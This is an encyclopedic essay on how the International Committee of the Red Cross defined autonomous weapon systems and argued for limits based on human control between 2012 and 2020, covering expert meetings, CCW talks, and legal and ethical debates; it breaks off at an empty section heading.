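# The ICRC's stance on autonomous weapons under Peter Maurer, 2012 to 2020

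## What the ICRC is, and how it defined an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a neutral humanitarian organisation based in Geneva. It works in war zones under a mandate from the Geneva Conventions, the treaties at the core of the law of armed conflict. In 2011 it raised its first public concerns about autonomous weapon systems, by which it came to mean weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Peter Maurer, a Swiss diplomat, became its president on 1 July 2012. Under Maurer, the ICRC first asked states to consider the questions carefully, and later demanded that they agree on limits based on human control over the use of force.

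The ICRC cannot make law for states, but they listen to it on weapons partly because its staff see what weapons do to people and partly because of its mandate. That mandate is to assist and protect the victims of armed conflict, and to promote and strengthen the law. The ICRC gave the first part as its reason for joining the talks on autonomous weapons in *Operationalising human control*, an article on the military website Grounded Curiosity. It cited the second part in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, its position paper for states. The ICRC also has a record of supporting weapons treaties. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in *ICRC on new technologies and warfare*, credits it with supporting the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions.

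### The law that applies to any weapon

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, limits how parties may fight and protects people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. Three of its rules govern attacks. The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, and protects civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting at the time. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take all feasible care to spare civilians, including when they choose weapons and check targets, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The rules set no numerical limits, so a commander must judge how many civilian deaths destroying a bridge would justify, and a good part of the argument about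 autonomous weapons is about whether anyone could program such a judgement.

The Martens Clause keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Lawyers disagree about its force. Some think a state must test each new weapon against it, while others read it as a reminder that an act is not lawful just because no treaty prohibits it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be lawful, a duty known as legal review.

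States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, including incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The talks have been held in Geneva since May 2014, informally for the first three years and in a Group of Governmental Experts since November 2017.

### The concern of 2011

Jakob Kellenberger, Maurer's predecessor, addressed the subject on 8 September 2011 at an annual round table on humanitarian law in San Remo, Italy. Philip Spoerri, the ICRC's director for international law, gave the closing speech. The ICRC's journal later printed both speeches in *International Humanitarian Law and New Weapon Technologies* (Kellenberger and Spoerri, 2012).

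Kellenberger distinguished three kinds of weapon, in order of increasing independence. Remote-controlled weapons, such as drones, were the least independent. "Automated" weapons work independently once deployed, and include sentry guns, certain anti-vehicle mines, and munitions that search for a tank and fire at it. "Autonomous" weapons would learn or adapt their functioning to changing circumstances, and nobody had yet fielded one. He called building one that could comply with humanitarian law "a monumental programming challenge that may well prove impossible".

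In the same speech, however, Kellenberger allowed that someone might program a robot to behave more cautiously than a soldier, and pointed out that the rule of precautions can favour new weapons. If a robot or a remote-controlled weapon would cause less civilian harm for the same military gain, a commander may arguably have to consider using it. Spoerri was also relaxed about responsibility, arguing that somebody always switches the robot on, and that this person and their side in the war answer for what follows, however distant the attack.

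Maurer was also in San Remo, as Switzerland's secretary of state for foreign affairs. In a short statement in the proceedings, *International Humanitarian Law and New Weapon Technologies* (International Institute of Humanitarian Law, 2012), he called existing humanitarian law an adequate framework. But he said some questions were unresolved, including how automated weapons and drones could fit with principles such as distinction and proportionality, and he hoped the ICRC would address them in its next report on the law.

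The ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law and the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts* (2011), dated 31 October, was a working document for the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which brings together governments and the movement's national societies. In its pages on new technology, the ICRC (2011) repeated much of Kellenberger's speech almost word for word and sharpened it in places. It asked whether a machine could tell a combatant from a hunter, and what a sentry gun that requires a password would do with a person who does not speak the language. It also asked whether handing life-and-death choices to machines is morally acceptable at all, and whether the programmer, the manufacturer or the commander would be responsible if such a weapon committed a war crime. The ICRC added that current norms did not sufficiently regulate some of these challenges and might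 need elaboration. It asked states only to consider the legal, ethical and societal issues before they developed or deployed such weapons.

In 2013, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the ICRC was still considering its position on autonomous weapons. It sent an observer to the campaign's first conference in London that April, and in September it urged states to assess the human cost and legal implications of these new weapons.

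### The expert meeting of March 2014

From 26 to 28 March 2014 the ICRC held an informal meeting in Geneva with officials from 21 states and 13 independent experts. The states included the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, Israel, India, Pakistan and South Korea. The experts were roboticists, lawyers and ethicists, some of them from the United Nations and non-governmental organisations. They included Ronald Arkin, who works on building ethical restraints into lethal robots, and Noel Sharkey and Peter Asaro, both active in the campaign for a ban.

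The ICRC (2014) published a summary on 9 May, and four days later it presented the highlights to the first CCW meeting on the subject in its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2014). The full report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (ICRC, 2014), followed in November, with a background paper that three ICRC staff members, Neil Davison, Nathalie Weizmann and Isabel Robinson, had drafted for the participants. None of these documents sets out an ICRC position. The summary records points that speakers made, without naming the speakers or claiming that the participants agreed, and the ICRC attached a disclaimer to the background paper saying that it did not necessarily represent the institution's views.

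The meeting began with the abilities of robots, which were limited in 2014. They were best at single, simple tasks in predictable surroundings. They perceived little of their environment, coped badly with surprises, and generally could not find another way to do a job after a failure. The first speaker explained that more autonomy would make them harder to predict, because looser rules leave more room for behaviour that nobody foresaw. Another speaker said it was already possible to build a weapon that selected and attacked targets with full autonomy, provided that the user would accept a high rate of failures and accidents. The obstacle was therefore that responsible armies would not want such a weapon, but its unreliability might not deter less responsible armies or users outside an army.

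The speakers agreed that no software of the day could make the judgements required by the three legal rules on attacks. Sensors could detect a uniform or incoming fire, but could not reliably tell a fighter from someone who had surrendered. Military advantage is even harder to assess, because it also depends on how the wider conflict is going. One participant answered that a weapon with a simple task in a predictable place might still comply. Others doubted that anyone could keep such weapons within those limits, especially once armed groups had them. Two speakers listed as possible advantages that a machine feels no fear or hatred, can take risks in order to be cautious because it has no life to lose, and can record everything. Several participants replied that a remotely operated weapon offers much of this with a person still in charge. That reply seems right about the recordings and the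 risk to the soldier, but weaker about hatred, which a remote operator can still feel.

Only two governments had public policies, and officials from both explained them. Under a Pentagon directive of November 2012, American weapons with autonomous functions must be designed to let their commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", but it does sort weapons into types. Homing munitions that pursue targets a person has selected are acceptable for attack and defence. Weapons that select targets themselves under human supervision are acceptable for local defence against missiles or vehicles, but not against people. Lethal weapons that go beyond these limits need special approval before development and again before they reach the troops.

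The British policy was worded more strictly. It ruled out the "autonomous release of weapons" and required that weapons always be under human control. But the British government defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction", and no such system existed. Officials said the automated weapons it did have were under human control because people set their parameters beforehand. The policy therefore ruled out a machine that nobody could build and placed no new limits on existing weapons. Participants noticed that the American policy, by contrast, covers present weapons as well as future ones.

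People on all sides worried about testing. A legal review under Article 36 is only as reliable as the evidence about how the weapon behaves, and there were no standard methods for testing autonomous systems. Davison, Weizmann and Robinson explained in the background paper that an adaptive machine may meet so many situations that testers can try only an insignificant fraction of them.

Responsibility proved less simple than Spoerri had suggested in 2011. Some participants repeated that a human always decides to deploy the weapon. Others asked how a court could convict that person of a war crime, which requires knowledge or intent, if the weapon did something its user could not foresee. Several spoke of an "accountability gap", and some thought the gap alone would make the weapons unlawful. Many preferred to rely on the responsibility of the state, which could be held responsible for a careless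 legal review.

They did not agree on a remedy. One camp, including the British government, held that existing law was sufficient, perhaps with more guidance on testing and reviews. Another wanted an explicit ban, or a new rule requiring and defining "meaningful human control". Almost everybody favoured keeping humans in control of the use of force, but the ICRC recorded that it was much less clear what "meaningful" or "appropriate" control would consist of.

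### Why "critical functions"

For the meeting, the ICRC had dropped its 2011 terminology. It now defined an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that can independently select and attack targets, that is, one with autonomy in its "critical functions" of acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking them. The phrase "critical functions" remained in use afterwards. The new definition no longer mentioned learning or adapting.

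Davison and colleagues proposed to look at how a weapon selects and attacks targets, and to ignore functions such as navigation. They argued that the line between automated and autonomous weapons is unclear, because both kinds select and attack targets within limits that people have programmed, and they seem to differ only in how much freedom those limits leave. Placing whole weapons on a scale from remote control to autonomy does not help either. An armed drone may take off, land and navigate by itself while a person chooses the target and fires, and choosing and firing are the functions that matter for law and ethics.

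These definitions classify Phalanx, a gun on warships that detects, tracks and shoots at incoming threats by itself, in different ways. In the ICRC's 2011 terms it would have been an automated weapon, since it does not learn. It also falls outside the British definition, because it does not understand higher intent. Under the American directive it is a supervised autonomous weapon. Under the ICRC's 2014 definition it is an autonomous weapon system, so that definition includes weapons that navies already use.

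The definition also covered many other weapons. Patriot and Iron Dome shoot down missiles and rockets from the ground. The Israeli Harpy, a "loitering munition", flies over an area until it detects a radar's emissions and then attacks the radar. The definition excluded ordinary armed drones because a human operator selected the target and launched the attack, but it would cover them if someone automated that step.

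Some participants used the phrase "fully autonomous" weapons for machines with artificial intelligence that would determine their own actions, make complex decisions and adapt to their surroundings. The ICRC stated in its summary that these did not yet exist. It also noted that opinions on the military usefulness of autonomous weapons varied according to whether people had only such machines in mind or were thinking of missile defences.

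The ICRC's wide definition included weapons that armies had already used for years, so there was existing practice to study. Armies had put limits on these weapons. They used them mostly for defence, or for narrow offensive tasks such as destroying radars. The weapons mostly attacked objects rather than people, and they worked in fixed positions and simple surroundings, such as at sea or away from towns. Studying these limits might show how much autonomy soldiers and lawyers already found acceptable, and what kind of human control went with it.

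Past accidents may also offer lessons. In Iraq in 2003, a Patriot system misidentified two friendly fighter jets as incoming rockets and shot them down. Davison and colleagues cited military researchers who blamed the designers for automating too much without considering how operators would monitor the system, and the operators for trusting it too much. In South Africa in 2007, an anti-aircraft gun malfunctioned in automatic mode during an exercise and killed nine soldiers. An inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, so that case is less informative about autonomy than it might appear.

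Under the wide definition, Phalanx and Iron Dome are autonomous weapons, so hardly any government that owns or wants them will agree to ban all autonomous weapons. Anyone who adopts the definition has to say which autonomous weapons are unacceptable, or under what conditions, and that is harder to argue for in public than a plain ban.

### The second meeting, March 2016

The ICRC held its second meeting on 15 and 16 March 2016 in Versoix, near Geneva, with 20 states and 14 individual experts. Most of the states had also attended in 2014. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) gives the working definition in its mature form: "Any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions." Such a weapon selects targets (searches for or detects, identifies, tracks or selects them) and attacks them (uses force against, neutralises, damages or destroys them) without human intervention.

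This time the ICRC defended the definition in its own name. It explained that it was not proposing a prohibition and that some of the weapons the definition covers raise no legal problem. It said the human's role mattered, whatever the manufacturer or the army called the weapon, because every weapon of this type raises the same questions. These are whether it can select and attack targets lawfully in the circumstances its users intend, whether anyone could hold a person or a state responsible if it went wrong, and whether it is ethically acceptable. The ICRC (2026) still defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. It now stresses that the user cannot determine in advance who or what they will strike, or exactly when and where.

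Some participants objected that the approach was too broad, particularly as a basis for regulation, because it included weapons that states regard as legal. One argued that autonomy in specific functions does not make the whole weapon autonomous. Another supported the ICRC's approach of starting broadly, looking at existing weapons, and finding out which features keep them lawful. Both sides have a point, and they may not be in conflict, since a treaty needs a narrower definition than research does. Even so, the objectors had identified work that the ICRC still had to do.

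The second meeting mostly added detail about real weapons. One speaker described the C-RAM, a gun system that protects bases against rockets and mortar shells. Its computer receives constant updates on the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and works out zones in which the gun may fire. Its bullets destroy themselves if they miss. A commander decides when to switch it on, watches it and can switch it off, and lawyers review it periodically. Nobody had reported civilian harm from it in 11 years. Another speaker said Iron Dome intercepted almost 90 per cent of its targets but had occasionally mistaken friendly aircraft for threats. Trophy, which protects tanks by firing small metal balls at incoming rockets, usually runs for a vehicle's whole journey, so the crew have no time to approve each shot.

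In 2014 Davison and colleagues reported claims that some South Korean sentry guns could pick out and shoot people automatically. Participants in Versoix, however, said that the Korean guns and a similar Israeli one left the decision to fire to a remote operator. If so, what had seemed the clearest examples of existing autonomous weapons for use against people were not autonomous, and the established practice that the ICRC wanted to learn from was almost entirely about shooting at objects. The ICRC could learn little from that practice about how to limit a weapon that targets people, except that armies had so far held back from using one.

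Weapons that move around worried the participants more. A Mark 60 CAPTOR mine sits moored to the seabed until it recognises the sound of a submarine and launches a torpedo, and nobody can communicate with it once it is in place. Loitering munitions search wide areas. Several of the models discussed still had a human operator to approve the attack, but the speaker expected that such types could become autonomous. The longer a weapon operates and the wider the area it covers, the less its user knows about where it will strike and what will be there.

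The ICRC had removed learning from its definition, but participants still saw it as a reason for alarm. Two explained that a machine that changes its own behaviour in the field is inherently unpredictable, and another could not see how it would pass a legal review. Each change would in principle make it a new weapon that needed a new review. This suggests that the ICRC had identified a real danger in 2011 and was wrong only to make it the test of autonomy.

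The discussion of responsibility was more precise at the second meeting than at the first. One speaker compared two standards for convicting a programmer or operator when a machine attacks civilians. At the International Criminal Court, prosecutors would have to prove that the person intended the attack or knew for certain that it would happen. Under Additional Protocol I, it is enough that the person wilfully accepted the risk. The gap in accountability is therefore narrower than many people feared, at least for states that have joined the protocol, and a state can be held responsible without proof of anyone's state of mind.

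The participants still disagreed about what to do. Some favored better legal reviews, but critics replied that few states carried them out, that nobody published the results, and that each state judged its own weapons. Others wanted a new instrument under the CCW. A third proposal was to determine what kind and degree of human control existing law requires, and to limit autonomy accordingly. This was closest to the ICRC's own position, since the ICRC had by then called on states to set limits on autonomy in weapons.

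The law requires a commander to weigh proportionality and take precautions for each attack. When a weapon may wait for hours before it fires, and may fire several times, it is not obvious when the attack takes place. The ICRC recorded in a footnote that the meeting had not settled whether switching the weapon on counts as the attack, or only the moment when it uses force. If switching it on is the attack, the commander has to judge in advance a situation that may have changed completely by the time the weapon fires. If the attack happens only when the weapon fires, there may be no person present to make the judgment.

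## What the ICRC asked of states, and what human control meant in practice

### From questions to limits

At the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014, the ICRC put six questions to states and made no demands. Most came from its expert meeting two months earlier, including what "meaningful human control" is and what armies could learn from the weapons they already had. It also asked whether autonomous weapons were necessary, since remote-controlled weapons might be able to do the same job. Campaigners wanted a ban, but the ICRC (2014) wrote on its blog that it was "not at this time joining calls for a moratorium or ban".

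The ICRC repeated this at the second CCW meeting, in April 2015, and again urged states only to consider the issues before developing or deploying such weapons further. But it also told them to agree on a framework for deciding when human control is meaningful. It said it had "serious doubts" that autonomous weapons could comply with the law "in all but the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments", a judgement it repeated almost word for word in 2019.

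In October 2015, in a statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee in New York titled *Weapons* (2015), the ICRC encouraged states to turn to "fixing limits on autonomy in the critical functions of weapon systems". It said this was urgent because military robotics was advancing rapidly. The call was easy to miss because it took up part of one paragraph in a speech mostly about other weapons. The ICRC later dated its call for agreed limits to 2015, and in April 2016 it told the CCW that it had already made the call.

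In a paper for the April 2016 meeting, *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016), the ICRC compared three ways for states to find these limits. States could improve their legal reviews of new weapons, define the problematic weapons and restrict those, or work out what human control the law and ethics require and derive the limits on autonomy from that. The ICRC preferred the third, with better legal reviews alongside, because there was already broad agreement that people must keep control of weapons. It asked states to make the search for limits their task at the CCW's review conference that December.

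By November 2017, when the Group of Governmental Experts first met, the ICRC had gone beyond encouraging states and said in its statement, *Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, that they "must now work to establish limits". At the Group's second meeting, in April 2018, it added in *Towards limits on autonomy in weapon systems* that a weapon beyond human control would be unlawful by its nature, and that ethical concerns might rule out autonomous weapons aimed at people. In August, Knut Dörmann of the ICRC was among the experts who briefed the Group on military uses of the technology.

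In November 2019 the ICRC told the CCW that states needed limits on both the types of autonomous weapon and the situations in which armies use them. In *States must address concerns raised by autonomous weapons* (2019) it asked whether weapons designed to use force against people are acceptable at all, and whether armies may use weapons designed to attack objects where civilians are at risk. It left open whether the limits should be policies, standards or binding rules. Four years after it first asked for limits, the ICRC had still not said where most of them should be, which made its request easier for states to accept but also easier to postpone.

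### The legal argument

The ICRC's legal case starts from the rules on attacks, which bind the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack, not the weapons they use. The ICRC told the Group in 2017 that these people cannot transfer their duties or their accountability to a machine.

Those duties consist largely of judgements about a particular situation. Whether a building is a military objective, and whether attacking it would cause excessive harm to civilians nearby, depends on facts that may change within the hour. In its October 2019 report on contemporary armed conflicts, the ICRC argued that combatants must make these judgements reasonably close in time to the attack. Any judgements they made earlier, as planning assumptions, must still hold when the weapon strikes. This makes the question that the experts left open in 2016, whether an attack takes place when someone switches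 the weapon on or when it fires, somewhat less important, because as the ICRC reads the law, the commander's judgement must be valid at the moment of the strike in either case.

The user of an ordinary missile chooses the target, time and place at launch, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon gives it a general target profile, such as the signal of a certain type of radar, and does not know exactly what it will hit, where or when. The user can make the judgements the law requires only by foreseeing what the weapon will do and limiting where and when it can do it. If it strikes in circumstances the user neither foresaw nor excluded, nobody has made those judgements about the attack. The ICRC concluded that existing law already requires a minimum of human control, and that autonomy beyond some point is therefore unlawful.

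In a statement to the Group in March 2019, the ICRC (2019) argued that using a weapon its user cannot stop would probably be unlawful if the circumstances were reasonably likely to change enough to make the attack illegal. An army might otherwise argue that its duty to call off an unlawful attack lapses once a weapon is out of radio contact, because the duty applies only where calling off the attack is feasible.

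The argument is much stronger on who bears the duties than on how much control those people need to fulfil them. A government that builds autonomous weapons can accept that the law binds people, and still say that a commander who knows a weapon's error rate and switches it on in a suitable place has made the required judgement. The ICRC granted in 2016 that this may be true of some missile defences. By October 2019 it also held that control built in by engineers at the design stage would not be enough without control when people activate and operate the weapon. But it admitted that existing rules did not settle how much supervision or predictability a user needs.

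### The elements of control

In November 2018 the ICRC submitted a working paper, *The Element of Human Control*, to the annual meeting of the CCW's member states. It proposed three practical elements of human control: supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon; predictability and reliability; and constraints on the weapon's task, targets, environment, duration and area of operation. The ICRC had listed much the same elements a year earlier. In a news release for the meeting, it urged states to make them the focus of the Group's next mandate and to decide what level of each to require.

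To supervise an autonomous weapon, an operator has to know what it is doing and what is happening in the target area, and may have to follow both constantly. In June 2018 the ICRC invited 14 experts in robotics, artificial intelligence and related policy to Geneva to learn how people supervise civilian machines. In *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, published in August 2019, it concluded that an operator needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a communication link or physical control to do so.

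Even then supervision often fails. People trust the machine too much, lose track of its state, or feel that responsibility has passed to it, an effect known as the "moral buffer". Air defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before operators could switch the systems off. Stopping a machine can also be dangerous, as when an autopilot returns control to a pilot who does not know what the aircraft is doing. The ICRC suggested that designers might build in an alert and a guaranteed pause before each attack, long enough for a person to step in. It thought direct human control over targeting would work better.

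The ICRC distinguished predictability from reliability with the example of an anti-personnel landmine. The mine may be perfectly reliable, exploding every time something heavy enough presses on it, and its mechanism is also predictable. But the soldier who lays it does not know who will step on it, or when, so the consequences are highly unpredictable. A loitering munition that searches for radars has the same problem, because its user does not know which radar it will find or whether civilians will be nearby. Better engineering can reduce malfunctions, but it does not by itself enable the user to know who will be near the target.

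Machine learning makes the mechanism unpredictable as well. A conventional program follows rules that somebody wrote, but a machine-learning system derives its rules from data, and its users often cannot find out how it reached a result. The ICRC warned in the same report that these systems can be biased, can be tricked by an opponent, and are very hard to test. Image-recognition software does not understand what images mean, so it makes mistakes that a person would not.

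In March 2019 the ICRC concluded that weapons that can set their own goals, or learn or adapt after deployment, would be unlawful, because the user's assessment at activation would immediately become invalid. The ICRC had dropped learning from its definition in 2014, but now treated it as a reason to call a weapon illegal. It was less clear about software that learns before deployment and then stays fixed. It described machine learning in general as a kind of "unpredictability by design" and said that a weapon unpredictable by design would be unlawful, which together would seem to outlaw this software too. Yet it expressed only "fundamental concerns" about such software. This left a large gap, since the ICRC itself expected that machine learning could become the basis of future autonomous weapons.

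Constraints can make up for some of this. A weapon that operates for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea can surprise its user in fewer ways than one that roams for a day. But battlefields are so unpredictable that the ICRC thought constraints alone would be enough only in the narrowest circumstances.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published in June 2020, rearranged the elements into measures that an army can take. Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, later summarised the measures in *Grounded Curiosity*. Some limit the weapon itself, including its targets, its operating time and area, and the effects of its force. Others control the surroundings, for example by keeping civilians out during the operation. The rest let a person supervise the weapon,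 understand it and intervene. Armies need to combine all three. The ICRC and SIPRI presented the measures as ways to reduce the unpredictability of autonomous weapons, or at least compensate for it, and recommended that they inform internationally agreed limits. The measures are more usable than the 2018 list because an inspector can check whether an army cleared an area of civilians more easily than whether a weapon was "predictable".

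### Two illustrations

A gun that defends a warship against missiles can serve as an illustration. It has one task, and its targets are fast objects heading towards the ship. There are usually few civilians nearby at sea. The gun stays on the ship, has a short range, and runs in automatic mode only while the crew expect an attack. An officer supervises it and can switch it off. It does well on almost every element of human control, as do most of the autonomous weapons that the ICRC found already in use.

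If a missile arrives within seconds, the officer supervising a ship's defensive gun cannot assess each shot. Air defences have shot down friendly aircraft, which suggests that the officer may also switch the gun off too late. Human control comes mainly from deciding when and where to turn the gun on. That decision becomes much harder to justify if the ship sails into a busy harbour with airliners overhead, even though the weapon is the same.

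In another hypothetical case, a small armed drone searches a city district for enemy fighters for an hour and attacks those it finds. Fighters hide among civilians, and a man with a rifle may be a policeman or may be trying to surrender. When in doubt, the attacker must treat a person as a civilian. Even if the drone detected rifles very reliably, the commander might still have no idea whom it would kill. The commander could shorten the search or shrink the area, but people would keep moving through it. The ICRC's 2016 paper stated that a commander would be criminally liable for deploying an anti-personnel autonomous weapon in a populated area if the weapon could not tell civilians from combatants.

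Having an operator check each target before the drone fires would solve much of the problem, but the drone would then no longer be an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition. A drone that could some day tell fighters from civilians better than soldiers do is a harder case, because the legal argument does not obviously exclude it in every setting. This is one reason the ICRC also relied on an ethical argument.

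### Two objections

The first case suggests that autonomy can serve the law, and the United States defended autonomous targeting in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the Group. It explained that the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" reflected a deliberate decision to permit weapons programmed to make targeting "decisions". It added that autonomy had already been used sensibly to identify and select targets and to determine when to engage them. On this view, more autonomy may reduce civilian deaths and improve compliance with the law if a machine can do these things faster and more accurately than a person.

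In October 2019 the ICRC accepted that new technology can make weapons more precise, and that data-analysis software may help people make better decisions and reduce the risks to civilians. But a person can use such software and still choose the target, so these benefits do not by themselves justify removing the person. This argument works well for a drone strike planned over several hours, but badly for missile defence, where a person would be too slow to choose each target. For missile defence, the ICRC relied on tight constraints instead.

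Campaigners on the other side of the debate also objected. In March 2019 the roboticists and scholars of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, or ICRAC (2019), told the Group that states that wanted genuine human control would, by definition, not be using autonomous weapons. The ICRC admitted in its technical report that an autonomous system is always out of human control to some degree, but argued that people can still exert some control when they design, activate and supervise it.

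That answer treats control as a matter of degree, which is persuasive for the ship's gun. But without a minimum, even very weak arrangements could count as control. In another statement that March, the ICRC (2019) asked states to consider two ways of setting one. They could rule out most autonomous weapons by requiring direct or remote control over all weapons, with specific exceptions. Or they could permit autonomous weapons under meaningful human control and prohibit particular kinds. The ICRC did not choose between these options. It agreed that "fully autonomous" weapons, meaning those beyond any human control, would almost certainly be unlawful, but it wanted a standard that also covered weapons armies already had or were developing.

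### What the Group agreed

The Group worked by consensus, so any government could block wording it disliked. In April 2018, Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Meaningful Human Control* (2018) reported that virtually all states wanted to maintain human control over the use of force, and that most used that phrase. When the Group adopted its conclusions in August, its principles did not include the phrase. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists ten "possible guiding principles", and the one closest to the ICRC's demand is that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained".

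A person can be held responsible for an attack without having control over it, meaning the ability to direct or stop it. For example, a government can satisfy the principle of responsibility by holding a commander responsible for launching a swarm of drones that nobody can control or recall in flight. The Group said elsewhere in its conclusions that responsibility could extend to intervening in a weapon's operation, but only "to the extent possible or feasible". The ICRC wanted intervention to be part of the standard for designing and using the weapon.

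The principles also confirmed that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that states must determine whether new weapons are lawful. Under another principle, states were to consider how the technology might help them comply with the law, which allowed for the argument that autonomy can improve compliance. Delegations did not agree on a remedy. Some proposed a binding treaty, others a political declaration or more work on applying existing law, and one view was that no further legal measures were necessary.

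In March 2019 the ICRC told the Group that states had agreed to retain "human responsibility – or control", a generous reading that treated the two as interchangeable. In August it argued more convincingly that states could retain human responsibility only if they specified the type and degree of control this required. Without control, a commander may have to answer for a strike they could neither foresee nor prevent.

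In 2019 the Group added a principle on human-machine interaction. In a statement that November, the ICRC welcomed it and asked whether a human should supervise a weapon and be able to deactivate it in real time.

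## The ethical case of 2018 and its extension to AI in 2019

The legal argument rests partly on what machines cannot do, so it weakens as they improve. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, the political scientists Rosert and Sauer warn opponents of the weapons that if their objection is that a machine cannot tell civilians from combatants, the machine becomes acceptable once it can. Rosert and Sauer would put human dignity first.

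The ICRC held a round table in Geneva on the ethics of autonomous weapons on 28 and 29 August 2017. The 14 experts included the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Alexander Leveringhaus, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch. Neil Davison wrote up the discussion and the ICRC's own conclusions in its *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), dated 3 April, six days before the Group's second meeting. In a summary on the ICRC's blog, Davison wrote that ethics had often seemed "something of an afterthought" in the international talks.

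The main question was whether machines may make life-and-death decisions even if the weapons comply with the law. The ICRC used the terms of the Martens Clause, asking whether the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience could allow this. It pointed out that moral revulsion has often come before a treaty. In 1918 it called chemical weapons "barbaric", and it later appealed to the "conscience of humanity" against blinding lasers, which states prohibited in 1995. Those campaigns were about what a weapon does to its victims, whereas the ethical objection to autonomous weapons is also about how the decision to kill is made, which cannot be seen in victims' wounds.

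### Agency

In this debate, human agency means that a person decides to use force and intends the consequences. The ICRC held that people's intention must be closely connected to the consequences of the particular attack, and that it is not enough for them to have developed, deployed and activated the weapon.

It illustrated this with armoured vehicles. The user of a remote-controlled weapon picks one vehicle, at the corner of one street, and attacks it now. The user of an autonomous weapon enters a technical signature, an area of some square kilometres and a period of minutes or hours, and the weapon attacks whatever fits. Even if the signature is precise enough to specify a certain type of vehicle, the user has not chosen a particular one. If two vehicles match and the crew of one are climbing out with their hands up, the user of the remote-controlled weapon can see this and hold fire,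 but the user of the autonomous weapon has made no decision about either vehicle.

A cruise missile may fly for a long time, but somebody has chosen what it will hit and when, so delay alone is not the problem. A landmine is a closer parallel to an autonomous weapon because nobody chooses its victim, and the ICRC described laying one as a primitive form of delegating the decision to a machine. The ethical problem therefore does not require artificial intelligence. Landmines are less useful as a precedent, because states banned anti-personnel mines largely for the harm they did to civilians, often long after the fighting had ended.

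The US government also appealed to intention, but drew a different conclusion. It told the Group in August 2018 that the key issue was whether machines help to carry out what commanders and operators intend. If a commander wants every enemy tank in a valley destroyed, a weapon that finds and destroys them has done what the commander intended.

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, took a middle position in a guest post for the ICRC's blog. He argued that under the law, a single attack can include many acts of violence, so a person need not approve every target. But he said the person must know enough about the situation to judge whether the attack is lawful, and the weapon must be limited in time, space, targets and means.

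The disagreement is therefore about how specific an intention has to be, and the ICRC did not settle it. It required a "sufficiently direct and close connection" between intention and result, without saying how close. It saw a significant difference between a weapon that flies for ten minutes and one that loiters for two days. Its argument gives good reasons to prefer the first but sets no obvious limit between the two, and some experts found it hard to say at what point a decision passes from a person to a machine.

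### Dignity

The argument from dignity is that it matters how a person is killed and how that decision was made, as well as whether the person dies. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations investigator on unlawful killings, had told the CCW in 2016 that autonomous weapons turn people into "zeros and ones". When such a weapon fires, nobody considers whether there is an alternative to killing. The argument also covers enemy soldiers, whom the legal argument mostly leaves aside because the law allows attacks on them.

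A week later the ICRC (2018) published on its blog an objection by Ariadna Pop, a Swiss diplomat with a doctorate in philosophy. If dignity comes from our ability to make our own choices, Pop argued, then any weapon that kills people against their will violates it, and autonomous weapons are no worse than missiles or rifles. If it comes instead from the high rank of human beings, then death by a lower being violates it, including death from an animal or a virus. Pop recommended avoiding the word "dignity" until people agreed on its meaning.

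Pop's objection works against the claim that autonomous weapons harm their victims in a special way, but less well against the claim that somebody ought to deliberate before killing. Yet an artillery crew shelling a trench does not deliberate about each soldier in it either. The crew differs from the user of an autonomous weapon mainly because it chose that trench at that moment, and that difference is the basis of the argument from agency. The ICRC explained the loss of dignity as a result of the loss of agency, so dignity probably adds less to the case than its prominence in the debate suggests.

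### Moral responsibility

An army can hold the commander who activated the weapon legally responsible for a strike, but a court might not be able to convict a commander who did not know how the weapon would behave. In any case, the ICRC thought legal responsibility was not enough, because moral responsibility also requires a justification. After a strike, an investigator may find that the target matched the signature the weapon was set to detect. That explains why the weapon fired, but it does not justify killing those people in those circumstances.

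A person can also decide not to attack a lawful target. A soldier may let a lone, exhausted enemy go even though the law allows shooting him. An anti-personnel autonomous weapon attacks whenever its sensors detect something that matches its target signature. This point about restraint is the most persuasive part of the argument, although the freedom to decide also lets a soldier act out of hatred.

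Some philosophers reject the emphasis on responsibility. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), Simpson and Müller replied to an earlier argument by Sparrow and denied that responsibility is the crucial moral question. They defended the use of autonomous weapons within just war theory, without relying on a calculation of lives saved. One can therefore reject the ICRC's argument without believing that only results matter.

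### Whether autonomous weapons would spare civilians

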